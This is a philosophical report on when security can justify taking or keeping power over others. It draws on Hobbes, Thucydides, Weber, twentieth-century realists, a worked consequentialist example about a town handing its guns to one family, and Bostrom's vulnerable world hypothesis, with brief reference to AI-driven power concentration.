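# Responsibility and Dominance: When Security Justifies Holding Power over Others

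## The claim that safety requires control over others

Some actors argue that they may take or keep power over others because their own safety, or everyone's, requires it. This report calls that claim the security argument. Rulers have used it to justify conquests and emergency rule, and some companies and governments now give it as a reason to lead in artificial intelligence. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version in *Leviathan*, published in 1651, at the end of the English Civil War.

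In chapter 13 Hobbes asks how people would live with no government over them. He starts from the premise that people are equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to stop worrying. When two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies, and anyone who plants a field or builds a house has to expect that others will band together to take it. Hobbes calls the resulting mistrust "diffidence". He thinks the most reasonable response is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. He adds that this is no more than self-preservation requires.

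Hobbes observes in *Leviathan* that some people enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, which they carry "farther than their security requires". Because such people exist, those who would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds" cannot survive by defence alone and must enlarge their power too. The frightened man and the man who loves mastery therefore both subdue their neighbours, and both can truthfully say that they have dangerous neighbours. A bystander who sees the conquest and hears this explanation learns very little about which man he is dealing with, a difficulty that applies to security arguments generally. Hobbes had described the frightened person's side of this problem in an earlier treatise, *De Cive*, where he argued that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, we cannot tell them apart, and so honest people too must suspect, anticipate and subjugate.

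Game theorists have since shown that this reasoning needs little ill will. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, call people who prefer conquest to peace "dominators" and contrast them with modest types, who would rather cooperate if the other side does. In a made-up example, a modest player scores 3 if both sides hold back, 2 for attacking someone who held back, 1 if both attack, and minus 8 for holding back and being attacked. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3p − 8(1 − p) and attacking is worth 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.9. A modest player who thinks the chance of an attack is above one in ten will therefore attack first, and will look just like a dominator.

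*War or peace?* (Vanderschraaf 2006) models players who learn from repeated encounters. A small share of dominators can gradually drive the moderates to imitate them, although some starting conditions lead to peace instead. Schaefer and Sohn argue that, on Hobbes's assumptions, war follows even without any dominators, because modest people also compete, mistrust one another and care about their reputations. Both models describe a world without government, whereas actors in real disputes can often talk, signal their intentions and build up a record. Even so, the models give reason not to assume that someone who seizes control loves domination. They also don't show that someone who faces a real danger has an honest motive for seizing control.

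In the first chapter of *De Cive*, Hobbes says that two kinds of conqueror are not "equally to be condemn'd", although he writes in *Leviathan* that nothing can be unjust where there is no common power. One allows others as much as he claims for himself and fights because he has to defend himself, while the other fights from vainglory because he thinks himself above the rest. But Hobbes also makes each person the judge of what his own preservation needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, his right of nature covers whatever a person "sincerely judges needful". Since people might judge almost anything needful, the right becomes in practice a right to everything, despite its theoretical limits. Outsiders therefore need more than the claimant's sincerity to check a security argument.

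### The five premises

A sound security argument needs five things to be true:

1. Threat: there is a grave danger.
2. Effectiveness: control would reduce it.
3. Necessity: no less controlling means would do as well.
4. Proportionality: the harm to the people under control is in proportion to the danger.
5. Fitness: this actor is fit to hold the power.

Suppose a town is a week's ride from the nearest court, and its strongest family, the Harts, offers to lock everyone's weapons in its own barn and guard them. The Harts say that two clans have been shooting at each other for years and that more people will die unless somebody takes the guns away. The town has good reason to accept if the feud is as bad as the Harts say, locking up the guns would end it, no milder measure would, the town can live without its guns, and the Harts are honest. We can test this argument by changing one of these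 facts at a time.

The case for letting the Harts lock the town's guns in the barn could fail in five ways. There may be no feud, only a single drunken quarrel that led to the shots and was settled long ago (threat). The feud may be real but fought with knives and fire, so that locking up the guns would save nobody, and nothing milder would either (effectiveness). The clans may kill with guns, but a shared armoury with three locks, and one key for each of three families, would stop them just as well and leave no family in charge (necessity). The barn may be the only thing that would work, but the outlying farms live by hunting, and more people would starve without rifles than the feud has ever killed (proportionality). Or the town may need a single keeper and be able to manage without its guns, but the eldest Hart son already collects debts at gunpoint, so some other family should keep them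 (fitness).

In each version, four of the Harts' five premises are true, which makes a failed security argument persuasive. But the argument needs all five, so moderate doubts about each one add up to a large doubt about the whole. A neighbour who thinks the threat is 80 per cent likely to be real, and each later premise 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones are true, should conclude that the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power).

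Hobbes himself casts doubt on several of the premises. He recognizes that control is not the only way to be safe in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where he writes that fear of oppression disposes a man to anticipate (to subdue others first) "or to seek aid by society". In chapter 14 he makes it a rule of reason that everyone should seek peace as far as there is hope of it, and give up the right to all things when others are willing to do the same. A person may turn to the advantages of war only where that hope fails. Hobbes also doubts that control keeps a person safe, remarking in *De Cive* that a conqueror among equals stays in so much danger that it would be a miracle if he reached old age.

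Hobbes says in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that nearly everyone believes himself wiser than most other people, because we see our own wit "at hand, and other men's at a distance". If so, when someone claims that safety requires them to control others, their word is least reliable on whether they are fit to do it.

The premises must also remain true. In *De Cive*, Hobbes defends the conqueror who keeps hold of the conquered, writing that nothing is more absurd than to release someone weak and so make him both an enemy and strong. A family that took the guns from fear of a feud will soon have a new reason to keep them, which is fear of the people it disarmed. That fear may be realistic, but the family's control created the danger, so the danger cannot count as a reason for having taken control.

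### Power to act and power over people

The Harts' offer conflates power to act with power over people. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". This is power to act, and it can come from a strong back or a full granary. Power over people is narrower. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the German sociologist Max Weber and define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, "including over the resistance of others". The Harts already had power to act when they had the most hands and the best horses, but the barn would give them power over their neighbours.

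Growing stronger doesn't always concentrate power either. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer actors can decide matters that affect many people, and fewer others can stop them. If every family in town doubled its stock of rifles, the Harts would be stronger than before but no better able to dictate to the others. Stead and Hobbs make a related distinction by treating the acquisition of power as only one part of their definition of the extreme case. In that case, an actor uses AI to acquire power, severely disempowers a majority of people with it, and entrenches the result so that nobody can contest or reverse it.

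This seems a sensible place to draw the line for extreme risks, but it leaves out a milder complaint. Once the guns are in the barn, the townspeople live at the Harts' discretion, even if the Harts never use the guns. Republican political philosophers call this domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, whether or not it does.

Many defences of such power come from two schools of thought, realism and consequentialism. According to *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, realists in international relations see a dangerous world with no authority above the states, in which each state struggles against the others for survival and preeminence. Realist ethics judges rulers chiefly by whether they keep their own state safe, and gives little weight to private morality in how they do it. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its results are at least as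 good as those of any alternative, and most of them count everyone's good equally. They would therefore accept any form of control, but only if no alternative had better results.

A realist ruler will usually justify power over others by citing the safety of his own people, and a consequentialist by citing the safety of everyone. The consequentialist's reason sounds nobler, and may be. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her work on Hobbes, Lechner points out that people can seek power for altruistic as well as self-regarding motives. But an altruist who seeks power over others still has to show that safety requires it.

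### Justification, excuse and responsibility

An act is justified if it was right to do, and excused if it was wrong but the actor is not to blame, or is less to blame. Suppose a forged letter, good enough to fool anyone, persuades the Harts that one clan plans a massacre, and they seize the guns. They have wronged the town, but they have an excuse. If the letter had been genuine and the other premises sound, seizing the guns would have been justified. Philosophers who think rightness depends on the actor's evidence would say the seizure was justified at the time even though the letter was forged. On either view, once the forgery comes to light, the Harts have neither a justification nor an excuse for keeping the guns.

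People also mean different things when they call an actor responsible. They may mean that the actor has a duty to take care before anything goes wrong. The Harts, for example, ought to find out whether the feud is real before they take the guns, and ought to keep the barn locked afterwards. They may mean blame, as when a child gets into the barn and the town asks whose fault it was. Or they may mean that the Harts are answerable to someone, such as a town meeting that can demand an account and take back the key.

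Hobbes's sovereign, the ruler to whom he would have everyone submit, shows that an actor can be responsible in one of these ways and not in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* describes the alternative to the state of nature as obedience to an "unaccountable sovereign". The subjects who set up this ruler agree not to hold it liable for its errors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, yet in Hobbes's earlier books the sovereign's acts remain its own and it bears moral responsibility for them. It can therefore be to blame without answering to any of the people it rules. Subjects keep some liberty to disobey. They may resist when their own lives are in danger, and seemingly also when their families or their honour are at stake, and their duty to obey ends when the sovereign stops protecting them. A powerful actor that promises to behave responsibly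 has usually accepted a duty in advance, but the promise does not establish whether anyone can hold it to account.

### Four actors who make the same claim

Four kinds of actor could make the Harts' speech to the town. One is a liar, who knows the argument is false or does not care whether it is true, and wants the guns for other reasons. Hobbes holds that even in the state of nature, a man who claims something is necessary to his preservation without confidently believing it may offend against the laws of nature.

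Like the liar, the self-deceiver wants the guns for other reasons, but he has come to believe the speech. Hobbes may have had something like this in mind in the dedication of *De Cive*. He wrote that the Roman people brought whole nations into "a specious bondage" under the pretence of making them citizens, and that people see their own conduct in others as in a mirror, with left and right reversed. He does not say how many Romans believed the pretence. The liar and the self-deceiver both rationalise by offering a reason for a choice that something else drove.

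The sincere but mistaken actor does not have that fault. This family really is moved by fear of the feud, but one of its premises is wrong. How far that excuses the family depends on how carefully it checked. The last actor is right, because the premises are true and are its reason for acting.

These descriptions combine two questions: whether the argument is sound and whether it motivates the person who gives it. A person can give a sound argument without being motivated by it. Hobbes makes the relevant distinction in *De Cive*, where "just" means one thing when applied to actions and another when applied to persons. *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* concludes that a man who acts in accordance with right is not necessarily just, because a just man delights in just dealing. Even if the Harts want the barn for its own sake, they may be correct that the town needs one. Their motive matters mostly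 to whether they are fit to hold power, because a family that wanted the guns before the feud began is unlikely to give them back when it ends.

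## Realist ethics: fear, survival and the ruler's responsibility

In 432 BCE, Athenian envoys told the Spartan assembly why their city ruled an empire and admitted that fear was only one of their motives. The Athenian historian Thucydides, whom realists usually count among the founders of their tradition, reports the speech in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, an account of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BCE). He had no transcripts, and he explains that he had his speakers say what he thought each occasion called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they actually said. The speeches are therefore better evidence of how an intelligent Athenian understood the case for empire than of anyone's exact words.

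### Athens and its empire

When several Greek cities came to Sparta to complain about Athens and press for war, Athenian envoys replied that their city had not taken its empire by violence. After the Greeks beat back the Persian invasion, Sparta did not want to keep fighting, and the allies asked Athens to lead them. Circumstances then compelled Athens to enlarge its power, the envoys say in Thucydides, "fear being our principal motive, though honor and self-interest came in afterwards". Eventually almost everyone hated Athens, some allies had revolted, and Sparta had turned from friend to rival. Giving up the empire no longer seemed safe, because every city that left would go over to Sparta.

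The envoys use the word "fear" for two dangers. At first, Athens and its allies feared Persia, whose army had driven the Athenians out of their city. That fear is a fairly strong argument for Athenian leadership, since the threat was real and the allies had chosen Athens to lead them. Later, Athens feared the allies themselves and the use Sparta could make of them. Like the Harts with their disarmed neighbours, it was then afraid of the people it controlled. The envoys do not say when one fear replaced the other, and perhaps nobody in Athens noticed the change.

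The Athenians also claim credit for restraint. They think it a law that the weaker should be subject to the stronger, but they say that Athens settles disputes with its allies under impartial laws when it could use force. They add that rulers deserve praise if they are more just than they have to be. They still think they owe the other Greeks some justification.

Two years later plague was killing the Athenians, a Spartan army had ravaged their farmland, and some citizens wanted peace. Pericles, the city's leading statesman, told them that it was too late to give up their empire. In Thucydides' account, he called the empire a tyranny and said that "to take it perhaps was wrong, but to let it go is unsafe".

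Pericles here concedes that Athens may have had no right to take the empire, but argues that giving it up would be dangerous. The danger was real, because cities with old grievances might well have taken revenge on a weakened Athens. But this kind of argument gets stronger the worse a ruler has behaved. If safety were his only concern, one would expect Pericles to look for a safe way to give up the empire, perhaps by freeing a few cities at a time. Instead, he tells the citizens that hatred passes while glory lasts for ever. Still, he did not think that safety required further growth. Before the war began, he had warned against making new conquests while fighting it, and said, according to Thucydides, that he feared the Athenians' own blunders more than the enemy's plans.

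After Pericles died, Athens went on conquering. In 416 BCE it sent thirty-eight ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a Spartan island colony that would not join the empire. The Melians had stayed neutral in the war until the Athenians plundered their land. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to the island's magistrates, and Thucydides sets out the meeting as a dialogue. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice. They say that right is in question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...".

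The Athenians are willing to discuss security, however. When the Melians ask whether they could remain neutral and friendly, the Athenians answer that Melian friendship would hurt them more than Melian hostility. Athens's subjects believe that a city stays independent only if it is strong, and that Athens leaves such cities alone out of fear. Because Athens is a sea power, tolerating an unconquered island would set a particularly bad example. Athens therefore fears what its subjects would conclude more than anything Melos might do.

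The Melians reply that if Athens attacks Melos, every other neutral city will expect to be next, which will strengthen Athens's present enemies and create new ones. The Athenians say that neutrals on the mainland do not worry them much. They offer to let the Melians keep their land if they pay tribute, but the Melians refuse to give up a freedom of seven hundred years. The Melians propose a treaty of neutrality instead and put their trust in the gods and in Sparta, which sent no help. The city surrendered after a siege that lasted into the winter. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent five hundred settlers to take over the island.

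The Athenians had some reason to fear revolt. Mytilene, an ally, had rebelled in 428, and its envoys explained, in a speech that Thucydides records, that terror had done more than friendship to hold the alliance together. Many more subject cities rebelled after 413, encouraged by Athens' loss of a great fleet in Sicily. But Athens lost that fleet in another attempt at conquest, which it began the year after Melos fell. Korab-Karpowicz, in *Political Realism in International Relations*, calls the reasoning of the Athenians at Melos seriously flawed. Melos was too weak to threaten them, and destroying it did not change the course of a war they lost. The premise that conquest was necessary fails too, as the Melians had offered a treaty. Athens could call that treaty dangerous only because its rule depended on keeping everybody intimidated.

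### The choice behind "necessity"

The envoys at Melos present their conduct as obedience to a law of nature, by which gods and men rule wherever they can. The American political philosopher Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, replies that "necessary" has two meanings. It can mean inevitable, as a dropped stone's fall is, or indispensable for some purpose, as a boat is for reaching an island. At most, the envoys could seriously claim that they had to destroy Melos to preserve the empire. They had not shown that Athens had to preserve the empire or run it by fear, and they did not know that destroying Melos would help. They had only an estimate of the risks, which sensible people could dispute.

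Athenians did argue over such decisions. Thucydides reports no debate in the assembly about Melos, but the biographer Plutarch, writing centuries later, held the politician Alcibiades chiefly responsible for the slaughter because he had spoken for the decree that ordered it. Walzer infers that others spoke against the decree and reconstructs the probable arguments. Alcibiades would have said that the killing would make revolt less likely, and his opponents that it was dishonourable and would cause more resentment than fear.

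Thucydides records a debate in Athens over how to punish Mytilene, a rebel city that surrendered in 427 BC. The assembly first voted to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children, but the next day many citizens were troubled by the cruelty of the decree and reopened the question. Cleon, who had proposed it, argued that the whole city was guilty. Diodotus answered that the fear of death does not deter rebels who expect to win, and that Athens would gain more by sparing the common people. His side won narrowly, and a ship carrying the new decision arrived just in time to stop the massacre, although the Athenians still executed the men they thought most guilty. The assembly had a choice about Mytilene, and it probably had one about Melos eleven years later, though this is partly guesswork.

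Walzer adds that only historians can call a decision inevitable, because they look back on it. While people are still deciding, the outcome depends on them.

Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* is a reply to Walzer, though the two agree more than one might expect. Hendrickson says that self-described realists rarely claim that morality has no place in war, and that it is mostly their critics who attribute this view to them. On his account, a statesman who pleads necessity has already made the moral choice to put the survival of the state first. Hendrickson defends that choice and points out that Walzer also accepts it, reluctantly, for the most extreme emergencies.

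But Hendrickson concedes that the doctrine invites abuse, because states tend to confuse survival with security. A state's survival is in question when an enemy may be about to destroy it, whereas its security can nearly always be improved. A ruler who treats every gain in security as a matter of survival can therefore always claim to be acting from necessity. The Athenian army, for example, landed on Melos while Athens and Sparta still had a peace treaty in force.

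### Weber's ethic of responsibility

If necessity does not relieve rulers of choice, they need some way to choose well. Weber (1919) offered one in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich after Germany had lost a war and while revolutionaries were fighting over what would replace the monarchy. He begins with the means politicians use, defining the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Anyone who goes into politics therefore relies on violence, even if other people carry it out.

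He then contrasts two ways of judging a politician's actions. Someone with an ethic of conviction (his English translators call it an "ethic of ultimate ends") asks whether an act is true to the right principle, and leaves the results to God. Someone with an ethic of responsibility believes he must answer for the results he could have foreseen. Weber's example of conviction is a revolutionary trade unionist who is unmoved when shown that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and leave his own class worse off. If things turn out badly, he will blame the world, other people's stupidity, or the will of God. A responsible politician expects people to have ordinary failings, and does not feel entitled to shift responsibility for the foreseeable results of his own acts onto others.

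Weber says that good ends often require morally doubtful or dangerous means, and that no ethical system can tell us when, or how far, the end justifies them. A saint may refuse to resist evil by force, but a politician who refuses will share responsibility if evil wins. Yet a politician who does use force cannot control all that follows, because he needs followers who want rewards such as adventure, loot, office or revenge, and what he achieves will depend partly on their motives.

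The ethic of responsibility permits a ruler to threaten, deceive and kill when he has honestly concluded that holding back would be worse, and it might permit him to take control of outsiders for the same reason. But he must accept responsibility for the reactions he provokes. The Melians had warned Athens that other neutrals would turn against it, so Athens could not blame anyone else for their hostility. He also cannot assume that his own side will act virtuously. The Harts would have to plan for the son who collects debts at gunpoint, and for whoever inherits the barn.

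Weber is also scornful of people who preach love against violence and then call for one last violent act to end all violence. He has similar contempt for the politician who enjoys power for its own sake. He thinks a politician needs some instinct for power but betrays his calling when he stops serving a cause and his pursuit of power becomes "self-intoxication". By that standard, a ruler who took power to meet a danger and wants to keep it after the danger has passed is no longer responsible in Weber's sense.

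Near the end of the lecture, Weber says he is deeply moved when a mature person who wholeheartedly feels responsible for consequences reaches a point where he says "Here I stand; I can do no other", the words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther when he refused to recant. So even a politician who judges by results will find something he refuses to do, whatever the calculation. Weber concludes that the ethics of conviction and responsibility complement each other and that a true politician needs both. This is puzzling, because he had earlier called them "irreconcilably opposed", a phrase that Brassard (2012) takes as her starting point in *Max Weber and the Moral Dimensions of Politics as a Vocation*. On a plausible reading, conviction gives the politician his cause and his limits, and responsibility governs how he pursues that cause within those limits.

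Weber does not say where the stopping point lies, and he probably thought no rule could determine it. This makes his ethic hard for anyone else to enforce. The politician must answer for the results, but in the lecture he answers mainly to his own conscience. Weber was blunter in conversation. According to his widow Marianne's biography, he told General Ludendorff that in a democracy the people choose a leader and obey him, and may send him to the gallows afterwards if he has made mistakes. Even that would protect only the leader's own people, because outsiders under his control can neither choose him nor judge him.

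### Realists as critics of dominance

Three twentieth-century realists gave reasons to distrust a powerful actor who claims to be protecting everyone. The British historian E. H. Carr, in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), attacked the idea that nations have a natural harmony of interests. Korab-Karpowicz quotes his view that privileged groups invoke this idea "to justify and maintain their dominant position". Carr argued that a ruling class prays for peace at home because peace keeps it in charge, and that dominant powers praise international peace for the same reason. One of his examples is Woodrow Wilson, who sent troops to occupy the Mexican port of Veracruz in 1914 and declared that the United States had gone to Mexico to serve mankind. Carr thought such people sincerely believe that what is best for them is best for everyone.

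Carr went too far when he claimed that all moral principles are products of interest. If they were, the complaints of the weak would be too, and nobody would have grounds for preferring them. Korab-Karpowicz objects that politicians' misuse of universal values does not show that no such values exist. Carr partly admitted this when he wrote that pure realism offers only "a naked struggle for power". A dominant state may also be right that its dominance benefits others, but Carr's argument gives us a reason to ask those others before believing it.

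He judged threats poorly himself. He wrote about Nazi Germany as if, like any other country, it would adopt the language of international solidarity once it was satisfied, and his argument implied making concessions to it. His example shows that a critic who is quick to see self-interest in talk of danger can miss a real danger.

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, tried to explain why nations deceive themselves so easily. He argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that groups behave worse than the individuals in them. A person can sometimes see past his own interests, but a nation very rarely does, and patriotism makes this worse by turning the unselfishness of individuals into the selfishness of the nation. A soldier may die for his country in a conquest he would have been ashamed to make for himself. Citizens will not sacrifice much for open greed, so their leaders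 need a moral story, which the leaders usually come to believe too. Niebuhr thought hypocrisy was perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of nations. His example was the Spanish-American War of 1898. President McKinley had called the forcible annexation of Cuba "criminal aggression" before the war, but after it the United States annexed the Philippines and spoke of its duty to the people there.

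If Niebuhr is right about how groups deceive themselves, a group's claim that it is fit to hold power deserves even less trust than one person's. But he argued from history and a theology of sin and did not measure how often groups deceive themselves, so someone who already trusts a particular nation can call it an exception. He thought it takes power to check power, so he did not draw a pacifist conclusion, and he later supported the war against Hitler.

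Hans Morgenthau, a German-born scholar whom Niebuhr influenced, put the desire to dominate at the centre of his theory. In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946) he contrasts it with ordinary selfishness. Hunger has a limit, but a man's lust for power would be satisfied only when everyone else was under his control. He concludes that every political act involves some evil, and that moral judgment means choosing the least evil of the acts that would work. A ruler who calls his control over others a necessary evil therefore still has to compare it with the alternatives to know whether it is the least evil.

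Morgenthau also refused, in *Politics among Nations*, to identify one nation's moral aims with the moral laws that govern the universe. Korab-Karpowicz explains that Morgenthau wanted statesmen to see every state, including their own, as one party pursuing its interests. They could then protect their own interests while respecting those of others, and reach compromises that a crusader would reject as sinful. Korab-Karpowicz doubts that anyone could prove Morgenthau's view of human nature by observation or experiment. Even if everyone wants to dominate, that desire does not distinguish more responsible claimants to power from less responsible ones, though it suggests that all of them should be watched.

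### Three realist claims

People called realists have defended at least three claims: that morality does not apply between powers, that a ruler's duty to his own subjects comes first, and that prudence is itself a moral duty. These claims have very different implications for control over outsiders.

If morality does not apply between states, a strong state's control of a weak one is neither forbidden nor justified. A state that takes this view cannot call its control responsible, or object on moral grounds if a stronger state controls it. Few realists go this far. Korab-Karpowicz observes that even Machiavelli, who justified immoral acts in politics, never denied that they were evil. The claim that morality does not apply between states also cannot support a security argument, because anyone who says that danger entitles them to control others is making a moral claim.

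The view that a ruler's duty to his subjects comes first has much stronger support. Morgenthau wrote that an individual may say "let justice be done, even if the world perish", but that a state has no right to say so on behalf of the people in its care. A leader who lets an invader in because he will not tell a lie sacrifices other people's lives to keep his own conscience clean. Hendrickson quotes Thomas Jefferson, who is rarely considered a realist, as holding that saving one's country is a higher duty than obeying its written laws. Realists have normally held that a state may break its word and use unjust means when its survival is at stake. On this view, a ruler could take control of outsiders, but only as far as his people's survival depended on it.

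Even this permission looks too broad if the ruler is a kind of trustee. A trustee who manages a shop for an orphan must put the orphan's interests ahead of a stranger's. He may drive a hard bargain, and he should not give stock away to a rival who needs it more, but he may not burn down the rival's shop, however much the orphan would gain. His duty to the orphan does not give him a right to use means that would otherwise be forbidden. The orphan could not have authorised the arson either, because the orphan has no right to burn down shops. Alexander Hamilton, in a passage that Hendrickson quotes, said something similar about states, which should follow their own interest "as far as justice and good faith permit". The eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel held that this limit applies even to self-preservation, whose means "must not be unjust in themselves".

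A realist will answer that a trustee can call the police and a state can't. If the rival were coming to kill the orphan and no help was near, the trustee could do things that would otherwise be crimes. This seems right, so the comparison cannot settle every case. But the argument justifies defending the orphan against an attacker, not locking up a harmless neighbour to make other people fear the trustee, which is closer to what Athens did at Melos.

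Another weakness of the appeal to a ruler's duty is that other rulers have the same duty. A Melian magistrate could agree that the Athenian generals owed everything to Athens and still have no reason to open the gates, since he owed as much to Melos. A ruler can use this argument to explain to his own people why he wants control, but it gives the people he wants to control no reason to accept it. Once he controls them, it is also unclear why they should not count as people in his care. In Thucydides, a speaker tells Sparta's allies that "supremacy has its duties", though he was urging them to vote for war.

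Classical realists such as Morgenthau also treat prudence, the ability to judge an action by its likely political consequences, as a moral duty. Prudence often counts against taking control, because people resist and empires overreach. One speaker in Thucydides wanted the Athenians to keep what they had rather than risk it by sailing for Sicily, but doubted that they would listen. Morgenthau was an early critic of the American war in Vietnam.

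But prudence is compatible with any purpose that has a prospect of success, as Hendrickson admits, though he thinks a ruler should be prudent about his state's security and independence. A prudent Athenian assembly would have stayed out of Sicily, but it might still have voted to take Melos, a small island that no ally was likely to rescue. It would have considered the Melians' deaths only if it thought someone might avenge them or believed that outsiders' lives mattered for their own sake.

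## Consequentialist ethics: weighing control against the danger

A consequentialist in the Athenian assembly would have counted a Melian's death as heavily as an Athenian's. That would have been enough to condemn the attack on Melos, which brought Athens little. But the same reasoning can justify controlling people who never agree to it, so a consequentialist needs a way to compare the harm control does with the harm it is meant to prevent.

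### Comparing control with the danger

The comparison needs six estimates. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody takes control, p′ the chance if somebody does, and H the harm that the catastrophe would do. Control then prevents an expected harm of (p − p′)H. Let C be the harm that control is certain to do, such as the loss of freedom or income. Whoever has control may also abuse it, or entrench himself so that nobody can remove him. If a is the chance of that and A is the harm it would do, it adds an expected harm of aA. Control is better than doing nothing only if

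(p − p′)H > C + aA.

Control is the best choice only if no alternative has a higher net value, meaning the harm an option prevents minus the harm it does.

Each of the five premises of the security argument corresponds to part of this rule. The threat premise concerns p and H, and effectiveness concerns the gap between p and p′. Necessity depends on the alternatives, and proportionality on whether the costs exceed the benefit. Fitness mostly concerns a, since a trustworthy keeper is less likely to abuse his power.

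To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a massacre in the Harts' town would do 100 units of harm. The Harts put its chance at 10 per cent if people keep their guns and 4 per cent if the guns go into the Harts' barn. Disarming the town would certainly do 1 unit of harm, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the Harts would then become tyrants, which would do 80 units. Storing the guns in the barn therefore prevents an expected 0.06 × 100 = 6 units of harm and causes an expected 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 5, so it reduces expected harm by 1 unit.

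But frightened people exaggerate, and if the Harts have overstated both chances of a massacre by a factor of two, the true figures are 5 and 2 per cent. The barn then prevents only 3 units of harm, and the town loses 2.

The town could also build the shared armoury with three locks. Suppose this would protect people less well and leave a 6 per cent chance of a massacre. The armoury itself would subtract only 0.5 from the benefit. Because no family could open it alone, the chance of tyranny would be 0.5 per cent, which subtracts another 0.4. The net gain is 4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 3.1.

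| | Expected harm prevented | Certain cost | Expected harm from abuse | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harts' barn, on the Harts' estimates | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Harts' barn, if a massacre is half as likely | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Three locks, on the Harts' estimates | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Three locks, if a massacre is half as likely | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

By their own estimates, the Harts should prefer the three locks, and their neighbours can point this out without disputing the Harts' beliefs about the feud. The barn looked good only because the Harts compared it with doing nothing.

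The case for the barn also depends heavily on the Harts' estimate of their own chance of becoming tyrants, and hardly anyone can judge their own character to within a percentage point or two. The barn breaks even at a 6.25 per cent chance of tyranny, and the town loses 3 at 10 per cent.

A grave enough danger, however, can justify trusting a very unfit keeper. If a massacre would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, and the barn were the only remedy, the town should hand over its guns even at a 70 per cent chance of tyranny. Some people will think this is the right response to a terrible danger. This reasoning also means that a would-be tyrant gains more by exaggerating the danger than by improving his reputation.

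### Permanent control and improbable catastrophes

If the Harts can never give the guns back, a small net gain doesn't justify taking them, because the town may do better by waiting. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose the Harts will know in a year how serious the feud is. For now, they think the chance of a massacre is equally likely to be 20 per cent or zero, which averages out at the 10 per cent they started with. If the feud is serious, the barn would cut the chance from 20 per cent to 8. Taking the guns permanently now still has an average net gain of 1. If the Harts wait and take the guns only if the feud proves serious, the town gains 12 − 5 = 7 in that case and loses nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.5. The massacre might happen while they wait, but waiting is still better unless more than about two-fifths of the harm that the barn could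 prevent would come in that first year.

If the Harts could be relied on to return the guns after a quiet year, they would lose much less by taking them at once. Taking control needs a stronger justification when it can't be reversed. But a massacre can't be reversed either, and an actor who waits for certainty may be too late to protect anyone. How long to wait therefore depends on how much the actor will learn by waiting and how fast the danger is approaching.

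Very large harms create a different problem. Suppose H is a billion, because the catastrophe would kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing. Any reduction in risk greater than five in a billion then outweighs the loss of 5 units in the barn case. Nobody can estimate a probability that precisely, so nobody can show that the reduction is smaller. With a large enough H, an actor could justify almost any measure against almost any danger. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who talks his victim into handing over a wallet by describing enormous stakes.

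One could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and a long series of small risks can add up to a large one. A better reply is to count vast harms on both sides. An unremovable tyranny might ruin the lives of the same future generations, in which case A is about as large as H. The answer then depends on whether control is more likely to prevent the catastrophe or to cause the tyranny, and if both chances are tiny, we can only guess which is larger.

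### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a consequentialist argument for global control that does not depend on tiny probabilities. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

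Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough to make one. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would have discovered it anyway. Out of millions of people, some would have wanted to destroy a city, from hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

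Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, we will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

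Easy nukes are only one kind of vulnerability. Technology might also give powerful states a reason to strike first, as it would have in the Cold War if each side could have destroyed the other's missiles in a surprise attack. It might give millions of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to disaster, as burning fossil fuels would if the climate were several times more sensitive to them. Or an experiment that everyone thought safe might destroy the planet.

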